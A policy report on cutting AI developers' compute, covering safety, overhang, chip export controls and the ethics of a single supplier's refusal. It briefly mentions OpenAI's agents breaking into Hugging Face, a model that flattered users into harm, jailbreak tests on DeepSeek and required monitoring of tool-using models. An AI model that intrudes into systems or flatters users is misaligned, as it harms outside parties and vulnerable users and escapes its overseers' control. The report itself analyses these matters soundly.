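Developers rarely publish how much compute their safety teams get, so it is hard to know whether they would cut safety work first. They might, because safety tests bring in no money directly and a developer can shorten them without shrinking the main run. Much safety research also takes years to produce results, like the long-term work that Demis Hassabis reportedly thought Google was neglecting. But when OpenAI's more secure environments were in short supply in August, it moved safety work into them first.

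Some safety work needs little compute. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of compute. Cutting monitoring could save more, because monitoring uses more compute as the models do more work. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, so its researchers would have to break or change a company rule to cut it. A developer without such a rule could cut monitoring more easily.

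Competition can make a developer less careful even when it has lost no compute. In December 2025, when Google was gaining on OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Relying on these signals, which include users' one-click ratings of answers, had earlier helped to make one model flatter users so much that critics said it worsened some users' mental illness. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst of this problem, and the signals had greatly increased daily use. A supply cut that let rivals catch up could create similar pressure, but we can't tell from one episode how often developers give in to it.

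#### Less secure providers

A developer that loses a supplier may have to accept a worse one. During the shortage of 2026, start-ups increasingly signed contracts "out of desperation" with unreliable providers, some of which lacked proper security, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Poor security makes a model's parameters easier to steal. The developer can't take back a stolen copy, and running it takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

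The report does not give the number of start-ups that did this or show whether anyone stole a model as a result. It is also about small companies, which have less choice than frontier developers. A frontier developer could protect its main model by moving less sensitive work to the weaker provider, but it would need enough secure machines for everything that handles that model's parameters.

A developer barred from legal suppliers may turn to smugglers. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* suggests that the US rule on remote access could set off a rush to smuggle chips from Malaysia into China. Smuggling would make oversight harder, because a cloud company can switch off a customer's access to rented chips, but nobody outside China could switch off smuggled ones.

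### Who gets ahead

Many supporters of chip controls care mainly about who is ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they stopped Chinese companies from getting around chip controls and from distilling American models. It argues that in a close race, companies would release models sooner and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate. A large lead would leave time for precautions and strengthen the American side in safety talks with China. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also benefit commercially from these policies.

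Anthropic supports its case with evidence that Chinese developers take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese companies have also often published their models' parameters, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. If these developers fall behind, the most capable models are more likely to come from companies that test and guard them better.

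These figures compare developers but do not show that a larger lead makes the leader more careful. American developers also compete with each other. In December 2025, Altman was responding to pressure from Google, which a longer lead over China would not have removed.

The size of the lead is uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* models the new US rule and estimates that blocking each 10 percentage points of China's rented compute would delay Chinese frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would require blocking about half of that rented compute. The article expects the gap in capability to be smaller than the gap in compute, because Chinese developers can distil or steal American models, and it raises the possibility that they will now try harder to steal them. If they do, American developers will need better security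 to keep risk from rising.

Restricting American developers might let China catch up. AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because it would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. This effect weakens as Chinese developers come to rely more on their own research.

#### Investment in domestic chips

A restriction may also speed up the growth of a country's own chip industry, as some observers expect in China. Anthropic sees little evidence that this will threaten the American lead. An analysis it cites expects Huawei's chips to provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's percentage could halve without its production falling, if Nvidia doubled its output. Anthropic also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips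 would slow China's move to its own. If he is right, blocking the imports should not speed up that move much.

These points concern the next few years. If China eventually makes enough chips for its own developers, foreign suppliers will no longer be able to slow them or set conditions on them. A restriction may therefore lower risk for a while but leave governments with less influence afterwards. The forecasts for Huawei contain little about the 2030s, when that loss of influence would matter most.

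### Progress after a restriction ends

Another objection to restrictions is that progress may return all at once when they end. *Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses "overhang" for the amount by which leading developers could quickly improve their AI systems if a restriction no longer held them back. It describes two simple models of progress after a restriction ends. In one, progress has an underlying path, and developers jump back to it as soon as they can. In the other, they resume at the old pace and stay behind by the length of the restriction.

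Suppose a developer's models would normally gain 16 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and a restriction stops all progress for one year. The table shows what the two models imply for the three months after the restriction ends, along with an intermediate case.

| What happens after the restriction | Points gained in three months | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|
| The developer catches up completely | 20 | none |
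| It makes up half of the lost year | 12 | 6 months |
| It resumes at the old pace | 4 | 12 months |

If the developer catches up completely, it moves at five times the usual speed and has little time to test each new level of capability. AI Impacts thinks it would only partly catch up. Developers learn from each large run how to do the next one, so skipping a step makes the following one less successful. Better models also bring in money, attract researchers and speed up research, and a developer misses these benefits while it is restricted. But chips keep improving in the meantime, which makes catching up easier. One estimate, from a comment on the LessWrong essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, is that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause. The estimate assumes three new generations of Nvidia's gaming chips, each four times better than the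 last. These generations have come about two years apart, so a fourfold improvement per generation would give only about an eightfold gain in three years.

A sudden jump also requires the restriction to end suddenly, or developers to find a way around it. AI Impacts therefore suggests raising a limit on training compute gradually instead of letting it expire. It also says that making compute more expensive creates no overhang. A developer facing high prices already trains the largest model it can afford, so it has no idle machines to start using when a restriction ends.

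Losing a supplier usually affects a developer more like a price increase than a legal limit on training. Machines that have been removed can't come back when a policy changes, but a barred customer could rent from its old supplier again once other contracts end. Even then, a developer that had fallen four weeks behind could jump ahead by only four weeks when it caught up, so a small supplier can't cause a large overhang by itself.

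Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for other technologies that had caught up quickly after a pause and found no clear examples. Land speed records were a partial example, but the catch-up did not last and few people worked on the technology. Readers suggested the treaties that limited battleships between the world wars. One calculated that America's aircraft-carrier strength then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, but another replied that the country would have built many carriers in any war with Japan. Heninger found the figures for total naval tonnage too unreliable to use. Because governments have so rarely paused an important technology, the lack of clear examples is only weak evidence that overhang would not happen with AI.

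Even if a rebound did follow, the restriction could still lower risk. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that the rebound is a side effect of the delay, and critics have to show that it does more harm than the delay does good. That would be true only if safety researchers learn most of what they need from very capable models, and the rebound leaves them less time with those models than steady progress would have. Nobody can measure in advance whether these conditions will hold.

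### Using supply to set conditions

A government can also use the supply of chips to influence developers without cutting anyone off. The case for this comes from compute governance, the study of how governments could oversee AI through the hardware it needs. One of its founding works, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues that compute is easier to control than algorithms, data or talent. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips, and a chip's owner can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a public algorithm. A few companies also dominate several steps of chip production. Governments could therefore use compute to find out who is building powerful models, favour some projects over others, and enforce rules by withholding chips from those who break them.

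In this view, rules for finished products would not be enough, because copies of a model can run on a few machines that inspectors would struggle to find. A model can also do harm before its developer releases it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Critics reply that chips tend to go wherever buyers pay most, so a ban raises their price more than it blocks their sale. Supporters answer that they don't have to stop every chip to keep a large advantage. Finding a data centre also does not show what runs inside it. To find out, the owner would have to monitor and report on its customers' work, which raises privacy problems. Dario Amodei has long supported chip controls, but he wrote in June 2026 that such measures, which mostly keep future options open, "are not enough".

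The US rule on remote access shows how conditions on chip sales can give data centres that want more chips a reason to collect and share information about their customers. To avoid a violation, chip sellers need records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). For shipments without a licence, sellers also have to tell the data centre that it will need US permission if it later provides the restricted service. It is too early to tell how accurate the customer information will be.

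Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* made a similar argument for the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set conditions for chip exports worldwide. It predicted that other countries would accept American export controls and invest in American data centres because chips were scarce. The next administration did not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, so the prediction was never tested.

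AI Futures Project proposes conditions that would limit how much compute American developers spend on making models more capable, without taking away any of their chips. For example, a developer might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, with most of the results and code published. That would leave only 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors with access to the company would check that it complied. OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D in 2025, so if nearly all of that went to capability, these conditions would cut its compute for capability work about tenfold.

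The 25 percent for safety would address the risk that a developer takes less care when compute is short. Publication is meant to discourage developers from passing off other research as safety work, since competitors would benefit from that research too. But the group admits that publishing too much could make the research less useful, because developers would avoid using their real methods. It would rather limit each company's risk directly, with outside assessors estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It gives an average limit of about 1 percent per company per month as an example, and warns that companies would press the assessors to report lower numbers. These proposals are untested, and their estimated effects come from the group's own model.

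When a supplier sets the conditions itself, its influence depends on how easily the customer can leave. If a small cloud company asked to inspect a training run, the developer could rent the same Nvidia chips from a competitor that didn't require an inspection. A bottleneck supplier such as ASML or TSMC could demand much more.

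## One supplier's refusal compared with many

A small cloud company that turns a developer away can expect the developer to rent the same chips from a competitor, so its managers may reasonably conclude that their refusal would change nothing. But each supplier's conclusion assumes that all the others keep selling, so it doesn't show that restricting suppliers in general would change nothing.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

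Philosophers call the managers' reasoning the replaceability argument. Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, which the journal *Etyka* later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He gives the example of a scientist who thinks his country should not develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them because another scientist would otherwise take it. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover observes that the argument would excuse almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since someone else would always take the job.

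Glover separately addresses the claim that one person's act makes too small a difference to matter. He imagines 100 hungry bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit eats one villager's lunch, he plainly harms someone. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice any one bandit's theft, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which he calls the principle of divisibility. By this reasoning, a delay too short to show in a developer's release schedule still counts as a fraction of a longer delay.

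Someone who says that their act makes no difference at all is harder to answer. The common reply of asking what would happen if everyone acted that way doesn't help, because, as the philosopher David Lyons pointed out, the question has to describe the act fully. The scientist should ask what would happen if everyone took such a job *when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it*, and again nothing would change. Glover thinks side effects offer a more promising reply. A scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, and the refusal may influence colleagues. Glover admits that these effects could be too weak to decide the matter for an obscure scientist with a family to feed.

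When a compute supplier refuses a developer, its machines also become available to other customers, and other suppliers may notice. But the direct effect on the developer depends mainly on how many suppliers have already refused.

### Ten suppliers with a tenth each

Suppose a developer gets 10 percent of its compute from each of ten suppliers, and its compute grows fourfold a year. The suppliers withdraw one after another. The delay formula for a lost share of compute gives the results below, first if nobody replaces any of the loss and then, in the last column, if every remaining supplier can provide a quarter more than before.

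| Suppliers that have refused | Compute left without replacement | Total delay without replacement | Delay added by the latest refusal | Total delay if the others can provide a quarter more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 28 days | 28 days | none |
| 2 | 80% | 59 days | 31 days | none |
| 3 | 70% | 94 days | 35 days | 35 days |
| 5 | 50% | 183 days | 48 days | 124 days |
| 8 | 20% | 424 days | 107 days | 365 days |
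| 9 | 10% | 606 days | 183 days | 548 days |

If the developer doesn't replace the lost chips, the first refusal delays the run by 28 days and the ninth adds half a year, although both suppliers provided the same number of chips. The first removes a tenth of the developer's compute, while the ninth removes half of what is left. Nine refusals delay the run by 606 days in total, compared with about 250 if each added as much as the first. A tenth refusal would leave the developer with no compute, and the run would stop.

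The table probably understates the later delays. It assumes that the remaining suppliers' capacity still quadruples every year, which is less plausible when one company has to provide all the growth. It also leaves out the minimum number of connected chips that a large run needs. A developer with a tenth of its planned compute might have to redesign the run or give it up.

Glover's principle of divisibility would assign each of the nine suppliers an equal share of the delay, about 67 days. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects this approach because a share of a joint result doesn't measure what one person's act changed. If five people save 25 lives and four could have done it alone, the fifth is credited with five lives but made no difference to how many were saved. Likewise, 67 days is a poor forecast of the delay caused by a particular supplier leaving. The first to leave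 causes less than half that delay, and the ninth causes almost three times that delay.

### Effects that only a group can have

If each of a developer's ten suppliers can provide a quarter more computing power, the other nine can make up the whole loss when one refuses. The replaceability argument therefore holds for any supplier that refuses alone. The remaining eight can still make up the loss if a second refuses, but if nine refuse, the developer is delayed by a year and a half.

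Derek Parfit discussed cases of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), as part of his account of five "mistakes in moral mathematics". *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) explains one of them, which is to judge an act only by its own effects. In Parfit's example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself.

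In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Julia Nefsky points out that someone whose act makes no difference can deny being part of the group that does the harm. Parfit had tried to define the group more precisely, but he later admitted that his definitions left out the acts he wanted to include. A supplier could make the same denial. If any eight of the ten suppliers can meet the developer's needs, it is not obvious which two are unnecessary.

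Parfit eventually gave up his appeal to joint effects. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that the mistake had been his own. He reasoned that only individuals make decisions, so each person should choose the act with the best expected effects, given what others will probably do. But the draft explains why the answer can differ for one person and for a group. Your choice is part of my circumstances when I ask what *I* should do, but not when I ask what *we* should do, because then we are choosing both acts.

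A supplier deciding on its own has to take the other nine suppliers' decisions as given. A government that can restrict all ten can directly bring about the case in the bottom row of the table, so the top row is of little use for judging what the government could achieve.

### Guessing what the others will do

A supplier rarely knows how many others will refuse, and Kagan's answer to the replaceability argument relies on this uncertainty. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the number of chickens raised, but one in 25 leads to a new order. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to be raised, so the expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered them singly. The customer doesn't need to know the size of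 the crate, because a larger crate makes the chance smaller and the effect larger in the same proportion.

The same calculation works for compute. Suppose a developer cancels one large experiment for every 5,000 chips it loses. A supplier with 500 chips has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a cancellation, so on average its refusal removes 500 chips' worth of experiments.

In the ten-supplier example, suppose one supplier thinks that anywhere from zero to eight of the others will refuse, with each number equally likely. If the remaining suppliers can provide a quarter more computing power, its own refusal adds an average of 61 days to the training run, even though it would add nothing if it refused alone.

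Mark Budolfson (2018) objects in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people often know more than this. He describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. A customer who knows these figures knows that one more purchase has almost no chance of pushing sales past that threshold, so its expected effect is far smaller than the average effect of a purchase. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have enough slack that many cases are like this one.

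Suppose, for instance, that a supplier sees a 95 percent chance that no other will refuse and spreads the remaining 5 percent evenly over one to eight further refusals. The expected delay from its own refusal then falls from 61 days to about three. Kagan's method is still correct, but its result depends almost entirely on the probabilities used. The delay also depends on how much spare capacity is available. When cloud companies had nothing to rent in October 2026, losing a supplier was close to the case with no replacement, in which even a lone refusal delays the run by 28 days.

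*Climate Change and Individual Obligations* (Nefsky) raises a different problem. It compares Ms. Lavish, who drives a large car for fun every week, with Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods. If the chance that one drive makes climate change worse is negligible, neither of them acts wrongly under the expected-value argument. If the chance is large enough to make one of Ms. Lavish's drives wrong, then a drive by Ms. Green that produces the same emissions and gives her the same pleasure is also wrong. The argument applies to each act separately, so how much each person has already done makes no difference. This objection concerns using expected effects to decide who acts wrongly, so they can still be used to forecast a delay.

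Philosophers also disagree about harms that seem to grow too gradually for anyone to notice a single step. Kagan argues that even then, some step must make a noticeable difference. *Making a vague difference* (Gunnemyr 2024) argues that Nefsky exposed serious gaps in Kagan's argument but did not refute his conclusion, and that the best theories of vagueness support it. This dispute matters little for compute, because engineers can measure a loss of chips or a delay of days whether or not users notice it.

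### Foreign availability

US export-control officials have dealt with the same question for decades under the name "foreign availability". If a buyer can get the same goods from another country, an American ban mainly costs American companies sales. Under Commerce Department regulations, foreign availability exists when the buyer can actually get the item from a source outside the United States, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective.

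The Commerce Department used this test in July 1989 to allow sales of ordinary desktop computers to the Soviet bloc, because companies in Asia and elsewhere were making comparable machines. The Defense Department objected. In terms of the ten-supplier example, the Commerce Department had concluded that the United States was one supplier refusing to sell while many others were willing.

Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the president could still keep a control on items available abroad for national security reasons, but then had to negotiate with the other supplying countries to end that availability. If the talks failed within a limited time, the control had to end. Congress replaced the act in 2018. The new law still describes controls by one country as generally less effective when the items are widely available from others, and it favours coordination with allies.

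Controls on chipmaking equipment show how coordination among suppliers reduces a buyer's alternatives. The United States restricted sales of advanced equipment to China in October 2022, which mainly affected American manufacturers. Japan followed in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September. In the meantime, Chinese chipmakers could still buy many Japanese and Dutch machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, although ASML said it was largely filling older orders. Once all three countries had controls, a Chinese factory that needed the most advanced restricted machines had few other places to buy them.

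The United States can also extend its rules to foreign companies. Its foreign direct product rules cover certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, including many advanced chips from TSMC. A single government can therefore restrict many suppliers at once, though it still depends on other governments and companies to help enforce the restrictions.

For AI chips, the conditions in dispute are quality and quantity. China can buy Huawei's chips instead, but they are in much shorter supply than Nvidia's, and developers have had trouble training large models on them. A ban that covers Nvidia, AMD and the other American designers is therefore more like nine suppliers refusing than one, at least until Chinese production grows.

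### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. He said Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" certain services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services.

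Microsoft stopped only specific services to one unit of the Israeli military. Its other contracts with the military and its cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

The unit seems to have prepared for the loss. According to the Guardian, it had stored as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre and moved the data out within days of the August report, several weeks before Microsoft announced its decision. Transferring that much over a 100-gigabit-per-second line would take about a week. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military did not confirm this, so it is plausible but not established that Amazon replaced Microsoft.

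This is a case of successful replacement only in a limited sense. Stored recordings can go to any provider with enough disks, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of connected chips and software that works on them. If the unit had built its tools around the AI services, they would have been harder to replace than the storage, but there is little public information about whether it had.

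The refusal was also unlikely to spread. Google and Amazon have provided cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under a $1.2 billion contract called Nimbus, which Microsoft had bid for and lost. In October 2025, the same three outlets reported that the contract forbids both companies from cutting off Israeli government bodies, even if those bodies break the companies' usual terms of service. If the report is accurate, Israel anticipated that providers might be pressured to leave and used the contract to bar two large ones from doing so.

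### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic also began with a refusal, when the company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

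The argument that "someone else will" turned out to be right about the Pentagon's access to a leading model. But OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's refusal may have influenced the terms. Replacement also took time, because the Pentagon allowed up to six months to phase out Claude.

#### Whether it could have cut off Anthropic's compute

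Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have cut off most of Anthropic's compute at once. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had held Pentagon cloud contracts since 2022, and Anthropic rented its machines mainly from Amazon and Google. No other supplier could have replaced both of them within months. By the formula above, losing 90 percent of its compute would have put Anthropic about 20 months behind. Losing all of it would have stopped its training and service to customers.

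The law gave Hegseth much less power than that. The designation rested on two procurement statutes, which let the government exclude a risky product from its own purchases and from its contractors' work for it. They do not let the Pentagon decide whom a cloud company may serve in the rest of its business. Anthropic said so on the day of the announcement, and the Pentagon's formal letter in early March was much narrower than Hegseth's post. A government lawyer later conceded in court that the post's wider ban had no legal effect.

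Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation under one of the statutes. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic unlawfully for criticising it in public. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute and scheduled arguments for 19 May. After these two orders, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its contracts, but other agencies could use it. Neither order finally decided whether the designation was lawful.

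Neither order restricted Anthropic's purchases of compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside the Pentagon, and Microsoft supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic signed its large contract with Amazon in April and its lease with SpaceX in May. Its October prospectus lists all four companies as suppliers, so Anthropic did not lose any of its main sources of compute because of the threat.

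### How one refusal can lead to others

If one supplier's refusal makes other suppliers more likely to refuse, its total effect can be much larger than its direct effect. Glover calls this kind of side effect a spiral. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, which leads more people to sell. He warns that nobody can say in advance how many sales it takes to start a spiral or how fast it will go.

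Even a small chance that one supplier's refusal leads to others can matter more than its direct effect. Suppose again that the remaining suppliers can provide a quarter more computing power, so that a lone refusal causes no delay. If there is a 5 percent chance that it leads seven others to refuse, which would delay the run by a year, the expected delay is about 18 days.

A refusal could encourage others by setting a precedent. Once a large company has withdrawn a service without a serious lawsuit or loss of business, managers at another company can cite its example, and so can employees who want their company to do the same. A refusal can also signal that the customer is risky, even to companies that don't share the first supplier's reasons. Nefsky doubts that an ordinary person's choices have much effect as a signal. A well-known company's refusal is more likely to influence others, just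 as Glover thought that a refusal by someone like the philosopher Bertrand Russell would have more influence than an obscure scientist's.

The evidence that voluntary refusals spread is mixed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, researchers at Yale counted more than 1,000 companies that had announced they would reduce their business in Russia. But the economists Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani found that fewer than 9 percent of companies from the European Union and the G7 with Russian subsidiaries had sold or closed at least one by late November. Announcements apparently spread faster than withdrawals. It is also hard to tell how many companies were following each other, since they all faced the same war, sanctions and public anger.

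In the Microsoft case, neither Amazon nor Google announced a similar cut in the following months. In the Pentagon case, some of Anthropic's customers reacted, but its compute suppliers stayed. Anthropic told the court that more than 100 business customers had expressed concern and that one partner had switched to a competitor, costing Anthropic over $100 million in expected revenue. Anthropic was asking for an injunction, so it had a reason to emphasise the damage. The cloud companies knew the law better than most customers and had a lot of money at stake, which may explain why they kept supplying it.

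The clearest case of restrictions spreading is the US rule on remote access to chips. Within two weeks, Nvidia and its resellers were going further than the rule required. Each had to avoid breaking US law, and they were not following a moral example. Because the legal threat applied to every supplier at once, the restrictions could spread without any one of them going first.

Refusing voluntarily also becomes more expensive for a supplier as others refuse, because the developer values each remaining supplier more and can offer it a higher price and a longer contract. In the ten-supplier example, the ninth refusal causes more than six times as much delay as the first, so the developer would pay the ninth supplier far more to stay than the first.
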